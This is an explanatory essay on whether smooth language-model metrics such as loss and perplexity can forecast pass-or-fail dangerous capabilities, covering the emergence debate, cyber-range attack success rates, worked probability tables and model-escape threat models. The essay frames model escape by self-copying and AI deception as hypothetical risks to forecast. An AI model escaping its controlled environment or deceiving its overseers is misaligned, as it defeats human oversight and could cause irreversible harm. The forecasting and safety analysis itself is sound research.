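# Smooth AI Metrics and Pass-or-Fail Harms: What Forecasters Can Conclude

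## Prediction scores, pass-or-fail tests and how they came to disagree

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, measure progress in two ways. They score how well a model predicts text, and they count the tasks it can finish. As developers trained larger models, the prediction score improved gradually and regularly enough to forecast. Task results have been less regular. On some tests, one model after another failed almost completely until a larger one passed. People who try to forecast dangerous uses of AI care mostly about finished tasks, such as a successful break-in at a company. They want to know whether they can use the prediction score to forecast when such tasks will come within reach, or at least whether its gradual improvement is a reason to worry less.

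In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that AI companies should use a prediction score to compare their models and inform shared safety standards, and he published OpenAI's internal figures as a start. Such standards would depend on some link between how well a model predicts text and its ability to do harm.

### Scoring a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens, where "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program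 picks one token, adds it to the opening and computes the probabilities again. It can always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling).

Scoring a model requires no writing. Evaluators take a text that already exists and look up the probability the model gave to each token that really came next. Suppose the text continues "all the". The textbook's model gives 0.44 to "all" and then, with "all" in place, 0.77 to "the". The probability of the pair is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of that product, which equals the sum of the two separate logarithms: −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08. Flip the sign and divide by the number of tokens, and the result is the loss, 0.54 per token. For a text of T tokens:

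loss = −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

where each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, given everything before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, about 1.72 in this example. The model is roughly as unsure as someone choosing among 1.72 equally likely tokens. A model that was certain of every token, and right, would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, so lower is better for both. Either number fixes the other, which is why Pachocki treats them as equivalent. Cross-entropy loss and log-perplexity are other names for the loss.

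Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its parameters (its internal numbers) to lower the loss on an enormous body of text. Next they train it on instructions paired with good responses, and then they often use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Pretraining loss is the model's average loss on text kept out of training, measured before the later stages begin. It therefore describes a raw text predictor, which can differ a good deal from the product people use.

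### Scoring a task

Pass-or-fail scores discard most of this detail. Exact match gives 1 if the model's output is identical to the target and 0 otherwise, so a sum with only its last digit wrong scores 0, the same as nonsense. Multiple-choice accuracy gives 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

A small change in a model's probabilities can turn a fail into a pass while raising its prediction score only modestly. Suppose an early version of the textbook's model gave "all" a probability of 0.32 and "the" 0.35, and a later version gives "all" 0.36 and "the" 0.35. The log-likelihood of "all" has risen by about 0.12, but the answer under greedy decoding has changed from wrong to right because "all" is now more probable than "the".

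When a task has only one acceptable answer, the two scores are closely connected. If the program samples its output, its chance of producing that answer is the likelihood, which is 34 percent for "all the". Larger tasks have no single correct answer. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on The Last Ones, a cyber range, or simulated computer network for testing attack skills. A full attack takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, in at least one of ten attempts, according to *How good is Mythos?*. Many different sequences of commands can get an attacker through such a network, so evaluators cannot look up the probability of a single correct text. Instead, they run the model and see whether it completes the attack. Its success rate is the share of attempts in which it does, and an attempt that stops at step 31 counts the same as one that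 stops at step 1.

### How the question arose

By 2020 researchers had found that loss falls along a power law as developers add parameters, data and computing power in the right proportions. The trend is close to a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, so a company could estimate a larger model's loss before paying to build the model.

In February 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that the company could learn little from that estimate about what the model would be able to do. Their clearest example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1 percent of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter version got it right 8 percent of the time and the 175-billion-parameter version 80 percent. DeepMind's Gopher behaved similarly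 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25 percent. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 percent, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60 percent.

They explained this by analogy with the weather. Seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day because single days vary much more. Similarly, any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might write, and performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text barely changes.

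Ganguli and colleagues worried that predictable loss gives companies a reason to build larger models, while unpredictable abilities mean that nobody can say in advance what those models will do, including what harm they might cause. They asked for research into how often jumps occur and whether any leading indicators precede them. Their own impression, which they called anecdotal, was that jumps affect a minority of tasks but are not especially rare. Their examples also vary in strength. In the third, programs written by Google's models solved a given problem 6 percent of the time at 68 billion parameters and 13 percent at 138 billion. Success roughly doubled when size doubled, which looks abrupt mainly in comparison with the very small gains at smaller sizes.

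Four months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed dozens of "emergent" abilities. It borrowed the term from physics and defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Many of the cases came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that researchers had contributed. Some cases were techniques rather than tasks, such as asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering, which beat ordinary prompting only in models of around 100 billion parameters.

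The case that should most interest forecasters is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design or training method was the cause, and suggested a different architecture. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same basic design, with about eight times GPT-3's computing power, and it beat chance, so even GPT-3's developers had misread its flat scores as a limit of the design.

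Wei and colleagues also warned against treating any particular model size as the threshold for an ability. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while models from other families more than twice as large did not. Better training data may explain this, but nobody ran the experiment to test it. A forecaster who waits for a certain number of parameters could miss an ability that a smaller model already has.

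The team also plotted the loss on the correct answers beside the usual score for six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, three that required written answers and three that required a choice. In the smaller models, the loss was already improving while the usual score stayed near chance, so the pass-or-fail score hid their progress. But the team could not use the loss to predict the model size at which the usual score would jump, and they saw jumps even under some scores that give partial credit.

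In the other analysis, they plotted MMLU results against perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text instead of computing power, and the jump looked much the same. This is limited evidence, because the Gopher models on that chart go straight from 7 billion parameters to 280 billion, so the chart cannot show how steep the climb was.

The catalogue has been cited more than 5,500 times, according to *Emergence* (2025). CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes journalists, researchers and members of Congress discussing emergence amid confusion about what the term implied. The models in both 2022 papers are now several generations old, and three-digit addition is no longer a useful test, but people still disagree about how to read the papers.

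### Sharpness and unpredictability

Part of the confusion comes from treating sharpness and unpredictability as one property. Sharpness is how steep the change is, and unpredictability is whether anyone could have foreseen where it would happen. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) named the two separately in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, where they blamed the jumps mainly on the choice of score.

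An AI ability could appear suddenly and still be foreseeable, or develop gradually and be a complete surprise. A total solar eclipse darkens the sky within minutes, yet astronomers can date it centuries ahead. House prices in a town can rise slowly for ten years without anyone having expected it.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as absent in small models and present in large ones, and concluded that nobody can predict them "by simply extrapolating the performance improvements on smaller-scale models". That is true, because a flat line at zero extrapolates to zero, but it rules out only one method of prediction. Another measurement of the same small models might still show where the jump will come, though whether any does has to be tested.

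How sharp a jump looks also depends on the chart's axes. The famous charts put size or computing power on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by ten. Forecasters plot against time, and a jump that looks vertical on a logarithmic chart may take two years. The vertical axis has no natural scale either. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* gives the example of Elo-style ratings, which count going from a 50 to a 73 to an 88 percent chance of outscoring someone on a maths test as two equal steps, though they need not be equal steps in mathematical ability.

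*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail score but climbs steadily on a finer one. For forecasting, the label matters less than whether someone could have used the finer score to predict where the jump would occur.

### What a forecaster wants to know

Three kinds of harm come up again and again in this argument, and they call for somewhat different forecasts.

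A model's cyberattack succeeds if it breaks into a computer network and reaches what the attacker wants there. Attackers can often try again, so the forecaster needs to know the success rate and the price of an attempt. A model that succeeds one time in fifty has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in fifty independent attempts, which is a serious capability if attempts are cheap.

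A synthesis route is a sequence of laboratory steps that ends in a dangerous chemical or pathogen. If the model supplies the instructions and a person does the work, the forecaster wants to know when the model's help will enable someone who would otherwise have failed to succeed.

A model escapes when it gets out of the controlled environment in which its developer runs it, for example by copying itself to outside computers. A single escape might be irreversible, so what matters is the chance of at least one success across all running copies. That chance may be far from negligible even when each attempt has a tiny success rate.

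In all three cases the forecaster wants to predict a date well in advance. Lead time is the time between a measure's warning and the point when a model can do the dangerous task. Response time is how long it takes to put safeguards in place after the warning. If a measure gives a warning in March and models can do the task in September, the lead time is six months. If the safeguards take nine months, even an accurate warning came three months too late.

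When a smooth measure such as loss falls with every new model, a fall alone is not a warning. Someone has to decide in advance which value counts as a warning, and that requires some idea of what models can do at that value. The end of the interval is also uncertain, because what a model can do depends partly on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and further training people use to draw out its abilities. Better elicitation can make the interval end sooner without any change in pretraining loss.

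People hold roughly three views about smooth proxies, the gradual measures used to anticipate pass-or-fail outcomes. Some think most of the apparent jumps come from pass-or-fail scoring, so anyone who tracks a smooth measure has little reason to be surprised. Others think only completed tasks cause harm, so smooth progress on an underlying measure isn't reassuring. A third group thinks smooth proxies are imperfect but still give enough lead time to be worth acting on.

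## The view that smooth metrics remove the surprise

The case for reassurance rests mainly on a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, which won an outstanding paper award at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They argued that a model can get steadily better at each token of an answer while its score on whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. If this explains the jumps, anyone who tracks the per-token improvement should be able to predict roughly when the score will rise.

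### How steady progress turns into a jump

Their model starts from the power law that links loss to size. For a model with N parameters:

loss = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss falls as N grows. They picked this form for illustration, and any smooth fall would serve. Undoing the logarithm in the loss recovers the probability of a correct token:

p = exp(−loss)

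Exact match requires all L tokens of an answer to be right. If each token has the same chance of being right and mistakes are independent of one another, then:

accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L × loss)

Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. An answer with one wrong digit has a distance of 1, and nonsense has a larger one. Leaving aside extra and missing tokens, the expected distance is about:

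token edit distance ≈ L × (1 − p)

A longer answer therefore multiplies the edit distance by L, whereas for accuracy it raises p to the power L, which is much harsher.

Suppose the loss halves each time the model grows tenfold (α is then about −0.3), and the task is an addition problem with a five-digit answer, with one token per digit.

| Parameters | Loss per digit | Chance of one correct digit | Chance of all five | Expected wrong digits |
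|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 | 14% | 0.005% | 4.3 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 0.5 | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 100 billion | 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 1.1 |
| 1 trillion | 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 0.6 |

The number of wrong digits falls from the start, but accuracy rises by less than one percentage point with the first tenfold increase in size and by more than 20 points with each of the last two.

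A forecaster who has only the two smallest models sees accuracies of 0.005 and 0.7 percent, which look like failure and offer little to extrapolate from. The losses, 2 and 1, are more useful. If the loss keeps halving, it will be 0.25 at 100 billion parameters, and the formula gives an accuracy of exp(−5 × 0.25), or 29 percent. The forecaster can therefore calculate the jump in accuracy before anyone builds the larger model.

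Brando Miranda, speaking for Schaeffer and colleagues in a 2024 interview, said that the exponential alone should produce sharp jumps, even for single-token answers. In this example, however, the chance of getting one digit right rises fairly evenly, and most of the sharpness comes from the length of the answer.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, applied the same formula to the top of the accuracy curve. Once the loss is small, the share of wrong answers is roughly L × loss, so halving the failures means halving the loss, which they estimate takes about 90 times as much training compute. On this account, accuracy rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. They also noted that the formula assumes the part of the loss no model can remove is negligible. This is reasonable for sums, which have one right answer, but less so for ordinary text, where several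 next words are often acceptable.

Multiple-choice tests produce jumps in a different way. Suppose three models of increasing size give the correct one of two options a probability of 0.40, 0.49 and 0.52. Their accuracy on that question is 0, 0 and 1. Their Brier scores, which for two options are the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct one, are 0.36, 0.26 and 0.23, where lower is better. Average accuracy over a whole test jumps only if the models pass 0.5 on many questions at about the same size. The formula for L tokens can't predict when that will happen, a problem Schaeffer returned to in a 2024 paper.

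The way people test models can make a steep curve look like a sudden jump. One cause is poor resolution. A test's resolution is the smallest success rate it can distinguish from zero, which is one in 100 for a test with 100 questions. The 1-billion-parameter model in the table can sometimes do the task, but it would have about an even chance of scoring zero on such a test. Another cause is large gaps between model sizes. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their experiments, OpenAI offered outsiders four sizes of GPT-3, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, so any change in performance between those two sizes appears on a chart as a single step.

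### Testing the explanation

The team tested these models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When answers had four or five digits, accuracy seemed to jump abruptly as the models got larger. When the team scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with size. Since the outputs were identical, only the scoring could account for the difference.

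The researchers then generated more test problems. If the explanation is right, small models should occasionally get a whole answer correct, but too rarely to show up in a short test. With the extra problems, every model in the family did better than chance on both tasks. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

This second result may be more useful to a forecaster because it concerns the pass-or-fail score itself. With enough attempts, a forecaster can measure a success rate rising from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred without needing a finer score. This is easy with arithmetic problems, because a program can generate and grade thousands of them. It is harder with tasks that take a model hours or need an expert to judge the result.

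The arithmetic tests covered only one family of models, so the team turned to published BIG-Bench results to see whether jumps occurred with particular tasks or with particular metrics. They first used a formula that divides the range of a model family's results by the typical change from one size to the next, so one large leap among small steps gives a high value. At most 5 of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench's contributors preferred showed signs of emergence.

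A high value on that formula only suggests a jump, so they also checked a list that Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 catalogue, had labelled by hand. In that list, jumps appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92 percent of the jumps.

That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the jumps would appear under two widely used scores even if those scores did nothing to cause them. A follow-up test dealt with this better by keeping the task and the models fixed. LaMDA, a family of Google models, had jumped on some tasks under multiple-choice accuracy, but the jumps disappeared when the same tasks were measured by Brier score.

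"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also suggests that some jumps may have been flukes. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper puts the total at around a million), enough for some to look abrupt by chance.

Their last experiment tested whether harsh scoring, if it causes jumps, can also create them where nobody has seen any. The team knew of no abrupt jumps in image models, so they trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the team instead measured the share of photographs whose reconstruction error fell below a fixed cutoff, the same networks seemed to gain the skill suddenly. Giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly produced a similar effect in networks that recognize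 handwritten characters.

In the Communications of the ACM article *Is It Possible to Truly Understand Performance in LLMs?*, Schaeffer uses basketball to explain the effect of a cutoff. If players must make at least 90 of 100 shots to count as successful, one player in a hundred may pass even though the average player makes about 88. A little more practice could multiply the number who pass.

The image experiments show that scoring alone can produce a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models were produced this way.

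### From a result about scores to a claim about safety

The paper came out in late April 2023, soon after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter that warned of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities" and called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from the university's institute for AI research, presented the paper as a reason to set that worry aside and said nobody needs to worry about accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Schaeffer was a little more careful in the article. He said AGI might still have huge consequences for society, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

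Koyejo made a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), calling the transition "much more predictable than people give it credit for". The House Science Committee also took up the argument, writing that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked the 2022 catalogue, according to CSET's explainer, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*.

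Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, took the argument furthest in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (2024). He used the example of a combination lock with ten digits. A model that gets each digit right half the time opens the lock about once in 1,000 attempts. If it gets each digit right 90 percent of the time, it opens the lock about once in three attempts. Progress looks gradual when measured by the number of correct digits, but sudden when measured only by whether the lock opens.

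Ng inferred that AI's capacity for harm will also grow gradually. He was confident there would be "plenty of time to spot issues in advance", as long as people keep monitoring what their systems can do and red-teaming them (deliberately attacking or misusing them to find weaknesses).

The argument depends heavily on that condition, as Ng's own examples show. The essay opens with a game of hide-and-seek in which his five-year-old daughter told her little brother to lie about where she was hiding. Ng wasn't fooled, because he overheard her whispering the plan. He expects AI deception to pass through a similarly clumsy stage. But people will get a warning from that stage only if they are watching for deception and recognize it.

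He also mentions AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its victory surprised the public even though Go programs had been improving gradually for years, so gradual progress did not by itself prevent the surprise. People who followed the field closely had a better chance of anticipating it, which supports Ng's view that the information existed.

### What the paper does not claim

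Schaeffer and colleagues claimed less than this, and their wording became more cautious. In their May 2023 preprint, they wrote that the choice of score was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the version published at NeurIPS later that year, they changed this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". In both versions, they warned against reading the paper as saying that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

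The published version also says that the power law may break at certain sizes, so that some abilities appear abruptly. The team wrote that each explanation could be true for different abilities. In September 2024, when asked about emergence in Imbue's *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024), Schaeffer said, "I think the jury is definitely still out."

Other researchers doubted early on that scoring could explain all the jumps. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic told Quanta Magazine that some remain even with continuous scores or single-step tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, similarly concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps, but that researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures during single training runs.

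The accuracy formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent and occur at a constant rate. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the first assumption is not really true, and in an appendix they call the second "empirically false". They kept both because the resulting curves resembled the published ones. The formula is good enough to explain the shape of a curve, but a forecaster who uses it to predict a specific accuracy could be badly wrong.

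The 10-billion-parameter model in the table has an average loss of 0.5 per digit. It might have a loss of 0.1 on half the sums and 0.9 on the other half. If it samples its answers, it would then get about 61 percent of the easier sums right and 1 percent of the harder ones, or 31 percent overall. Applying the formula to the average loss gives 8 percent. The formula underestimates success whenever the loss varies from problem to problem, and underestimating is the worse error when forecasting a dangerous ability.

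The paper's conclusions also concern fixed outputs. Rescoring a set of answers can reveal progress that a harsh score hid, but not what the same model would have done with a better prompt, with tools or after further training. For example, rescoring answers that a model gave without step-by-step reasoning could not have revealed the gains from using it.

The team also could not examine every model behind the original claims. Google had not released PaLM or its outputs, so the team could not rescore PaLM's surprising result on Word in Context.

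### The missing premise

Smooth improvement under some score doesn't by itself show that no dangerous ability will surprise us. That conclusion needs the further premise that somebody will find the right smooth measure before a model can do the dangerous task, and will know what value of it corresponds to success. The paper doesn't supply this premise, and its experiments don't test it.

After an ability jumps on one measure, a researcher can almost always find another on which it improves smoothly. As *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out, Schaeffer and colleagues chose their finer scores after other researchers had found the jumps. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, also objected in *Quanta Magazine* that the Schaeffer paper offers no way to predict which scores will jump, or when, and that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable".

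Schaeffer's summary of the lesson in the Imbue interview is closer to this than to the reassurance in the press. He said that anyone who wants to predict a model's abilities has to think through how the model improves, how the score changes with that improvement and how much test data there is. This advice helps only people who know which ability to forecast.

It is easy to find a smooth metric for arithmetic, because the number of correct digits is an obvious measure of progress. CSET's explainer describes a harder case. The RAND Corporation, a research organization, had groups of people plan biological attacks, some with a language model's help and some without. Devising and scoring the plans took hundreds of hours, and the models of the time didn't seem to help. Forecasting when a later model would help requires a continuous measure that rises before models start to make a difference.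 Correct tokens are a poor candidate, since two useful plans might have hardly a sentence in common.

Even with a measure, the forecaster has to convert it into a success rate. This was possible in the arithmetic example because the answer had five tokens, so a loss of 0.5 meant success about 8 percent of the time. If the answer had 50 tokens, the same loss would mean success about once in 70 billion attempts. A break-in at a company has no single correct text, so there is no obvious value to use for L, and a model can also notice a mistake and try something else. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict that the loss will fall to 0.5 and still not know whether the model will succeed 8 percent of the time or almost never.

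## The view that only completed tasks matter for risk

Some people who work on AI risk are not reassured by smooth metrics. They argue that a prediction score does no harm in itself, so its gradual improvement matters only if it helps people forecast when a model will be able to complete a dangerous task.

Four arguments support this view, from people who disagree about much else, including how dangerous AI is. Two show that success rates will rise steeply. The other two cast doubt on whether forecasters can predict the date of that rise, and they matter more because a forecaster can cope with a steep rise if its date is predictable.

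### No partial credit

The simplest argument for this view comes from Jason Wei, first author on the 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities. When critics blamed the jumps in performance on harsh scoring, he replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* with the example of 15 + 23. Someone who asks ChatGPT for that sum wants only 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei saw little use in partial credit when testing whether a model can add, and he thought any rule for assigning it would be arbitrary. He also favored strict scoring because researchers work to improve whatever number they report, so that number should measure what people want from the model.

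A LessWrong reader who welcomed the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues commented that people could live with an AI able to design nine-tenths of a pathogen but might not survive one that could design the whole thing.

Completed tasks are the result to worry about, but whether anyone can predict them is a separate question. Sailors check air pressure only because it often changes before the weather does. Similarly, the number of wrong digits in a model's answers could be a poor measure of whether it can add but a good predictor of when it will be able to. Nobody in the dispute denies that large models can complete tasks that small ones can't, as Quanta Magazine reported.

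Wei accepts this reply. He wrote that a smooth substitute would be "very significant" if it allowed people to predict the strict score. His proposed test was to take the accuracy and loss of several small models, forecast the loss of a large one, and convert that loss into exact-match accuracy. At the time, he had seen no substantial evidence that this worked, and he called it an open question.

Wei also answered two objections to how people plot the curves. Some critics thought the logarithmic axis created the jumps, so he replotted one chart on a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Others said the curve would look smooth if developers trained models at every size in between. Wei thought that was reasonable in theory, but replied that scores below the threshold would still be flat and give no warning.

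In Wei's most troubling examples for a forecaster, a finer score gave no clear warning either. On a BIG-Bench task that asks models to transliterate text using the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss itself bends sharply at a certain model size, so extending the trend from smaller models would have given the wrong loss for larger ones. On a few other tests, results got worse through several model sizes and then improved sharply. Wei doubted that any change of metric would make those curves predictable. He contrasted them with GPT-4's loss, which OpenAI could predict on some tests from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. He wrote that some other behaviors were unpredictable even from models trained with half as much.

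These cases show that smooth measures sometimes fail on particular tasks, which is evidence of unpredictability. They have little to do with the sum 15 + 23, because the principle that only the right answer counts would be just as true if smooth measures never failed.

### Many steps have to go right together

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with part of the mirage paper. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, he describes an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can reach grows steadily with training, so a coach who measures it can see success coming. The chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for much of that time, then climbs quickly as the athlete's usual height approaches one metre.

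Barak still doesn't think all emergent abilities are a mirage. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a model to get several steps right in a row, and one mistake can make the later steps wrong too. He compares this to tossing several weighted coins and needing heads on every one.

If a cyberattack has 20 steps and any failed step ends the attempt, the attack succeeds with probability p²⁰, where p is the probability that each step succeeds, independently of the others. This is the earlier formula for answers, with steps in place of tokens.

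| Reliability per step | Average steps completed before the first failure | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 1% |
| 90% | 7.9 | 12% |
| 95% | 12.2 | 36% |
| 99% | 18.0 | 82% |

Raising the success rate per step from 80 to 90 percent makes the whole attack about ten times as likely to succeed, even though the rise looks like ordinary progress. Raising it from 95 to 99 percent more than doubles the attack's chance of success.

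The last column is steep, but a forecaster who knows the 20 steps and can measure each one can calculate it. The attack becomes more likely than not to succeed at about 97 percent reliability per step, so the forecaster only has to predict when reliability will reach that level. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) makes this reply in general terms. If an ability combines several skills, its curve will look emergent because the success rates of the skills multiply. Anyone who has a valid list of the skills, and finds that each improves predictably, can accurately predict progress on the ability.

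The calculation does magnify errors. Suppose a forecaster measures a 90 percent success rate per step and could be off by two points in either direction. The attack would work 8 percent of the time if the true rate is 88 percent, and 19 percent of the time if it is 92 percent. That range is wide, but the forecast is still useful.

Barak's second, stronger objection is that people may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before any human or machine has solved it. He concludes that a company could predict a model's loss precisely and still not know which tasks it would solve that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power could not. *Foundational Challenges* concedes much of this, since it calls for more research on how to find the right breakdown and whether an approximate one is good enough.

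An approximate breakdown can mislead badly when the steps are unequal. Suppose a model is 99 percent reliable on 19 of the steps and 5 percent reliable on the remaining one, perhaps because it requires finding a new flaw in well-defended software. The average reliability is 94 percent. If every step were that reliable, the attack would succeed about 31 percent of the time, but it actually succeeds 4 percent of the time. Now suppose the next model improves only on the hard step, to 90 percent. The average rises to about 99 percent, while the attack's success rate rises from 4 to 74 percent.

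A forecaster who had left the hard step off the list would do worse. From the other 19 steps, they would estimate that the attack was already 83 percent likely to work. When it kept failing, they might well stop trusting the method shortly before the model gained the missing skill. In both examples, the error comes from not knowing which skill is holding the model back, not from the multiplication.

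### Finding the smooth measure after the jump

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind raise a related doubt, though on balance they expect few large surprises. Their safety plan relies on what they call approximate continuity, the assumption that general AI abilities will grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort, though the growth could be very fast in calendar time. The plan needs this assumption because it deals with abilities that people can foresee over the next few increases in scale and leaves more powerful ones for later.

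While defending the assumption, they considered the argument that finer scores make the jumps disappear, but they weren't sure it helped. They wrote that people usually care about the pass-or-fail score, and that it isn't clear anyone can predict it from a related, smoother score. They suspected hindsight bias, with researchers identifying the smooth score only after seeing a jump in the pass-or-fail one.

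Shah and colleagues also explained why the natural score tends to come first. One of the best ways to discover a new ability is to release a model and see what people use it for. People use a model for a task once it does the task well enough to be useful, so discovery depends on something close to a pass. Some tasks also have no obvious finer score. A program that a model writes either passes its tests or doesn't, and Shah and colleagues list this among the many measurements with no straightforward alternative.

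Barak's post gives an example of how much a researcher may need to know to find a smooth measure. He and several colleagues trained networks to determine whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string is odd or even. The networks' error and loss both fell abruptly during training, but the weights on the relevant positions had been growing more gradually. A researcher can use those weights to measure progress only after learning which positions are relevant, which is most of the solution.

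Readers argued over the same problem in the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues. One asked which alternative score a forecaster should have picked beforehand. This reader argued that researchers had chosen accuracy for these tasks without considering how it would change with model size, so a jump in accuracy was a real surprise.

Another reader replied that partial credit is a natural idea, and that people might have used it from the start if they weren't used to grading students. Examiners mostly mark final answers because finer marking takes effort and because they can't look up the probability a student gave to each answer. The reader also predicted that researchers who keep using token edit distance and Brier scores will keep seeing gradual progress on most benchmarks.

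That is a fair test of the charge of hindsight because it fixes the scores in advance. But even if it succeeded, a forecaster still wouldn't know what edit distance corresponds to a working attack. Two and a half years after the paper appeared, a critic in the same discussion was still asking what the new scores had successfully predicted.

A good reply to the hindsight argument is that a measure discovered after one jump in ability may still help forecast the next. Once researchers have learned to count correct digits, or completed steps in an attack, they can choose that score before they test another model. The hindsight argument therefore applies most strongly to kinds of ability that no model has yet shown, including some of those that worry safety researchers most.

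Shah and colleagues also found that on most tasks with reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points. In their literature search, they found only a few models that had gone from chance to above 90 percent in a single step. One was GPT-3 on a set of math word problems. Another was GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. That test came from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. In both cases, developers had increased training compute by roughly a factor of ten or more, which they seldom do in one step. Scores averaged over many tasks tended not to show large, sudden jumps.

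They judged from this that the evidence for continuity was "relatively robust". They can tolerate some surprises if they are rare, confined to narrow abilities and not so large that a model goes from completely incapable to reliable in one jump. They reason that the harms they worry about involve complex plans, which need reliable performance across many steps, and that a model with one suddenly improved skill will probably get stuck on something else.

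The reassurance is weaker for harms that don't require a reliable model. A 50-point jump could take a model from never completing an attack to completing it half the time, and an attacker who can try again can tolerate the failures. The survey is also better evidence about abilities in general than about any one ability. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that results on individual tasks are often hard to predict even when the benchmark average is roughly predictable, and someone forecasting cyberattacks has to predict an individual task.

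### What a loss value leaves out

When Pachocki published OpenAI's losses as a chart on November 22, 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the chart's vertical axis. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reproduces his post. Forecasters can easily extend the line to a lower loss, but it is difficult to predict what a model will be able to do at each value.

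Yudkowsky had taken this position five years earlier, in a forum exchange about GPT-3. It followed his published debate with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected more gradual progress. One commenter had charted the best language models' scores on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. By that measure GPT-3 was only about one or two years ahead of the trend, and the commenter didn't find it very shocking.

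The writer Gwern replied that the chart was "a precise answer to the wrong question". Readers quoted the reply again when they discussed the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues. The chart showed loss in bits per character, which uses base-2 logarithms and averages over characters instead of tokens. According to Gwern, a model at 0.95 was a laughable toy, one at 0.90 was largely useless and one at 0.80 was useful, and no one could have known this from the numbers alone. Gwern then imagined asking a forecaster who relied on such charts at what value a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet. The imagined forecaster didn't know, but offered to extend the line a bit further.

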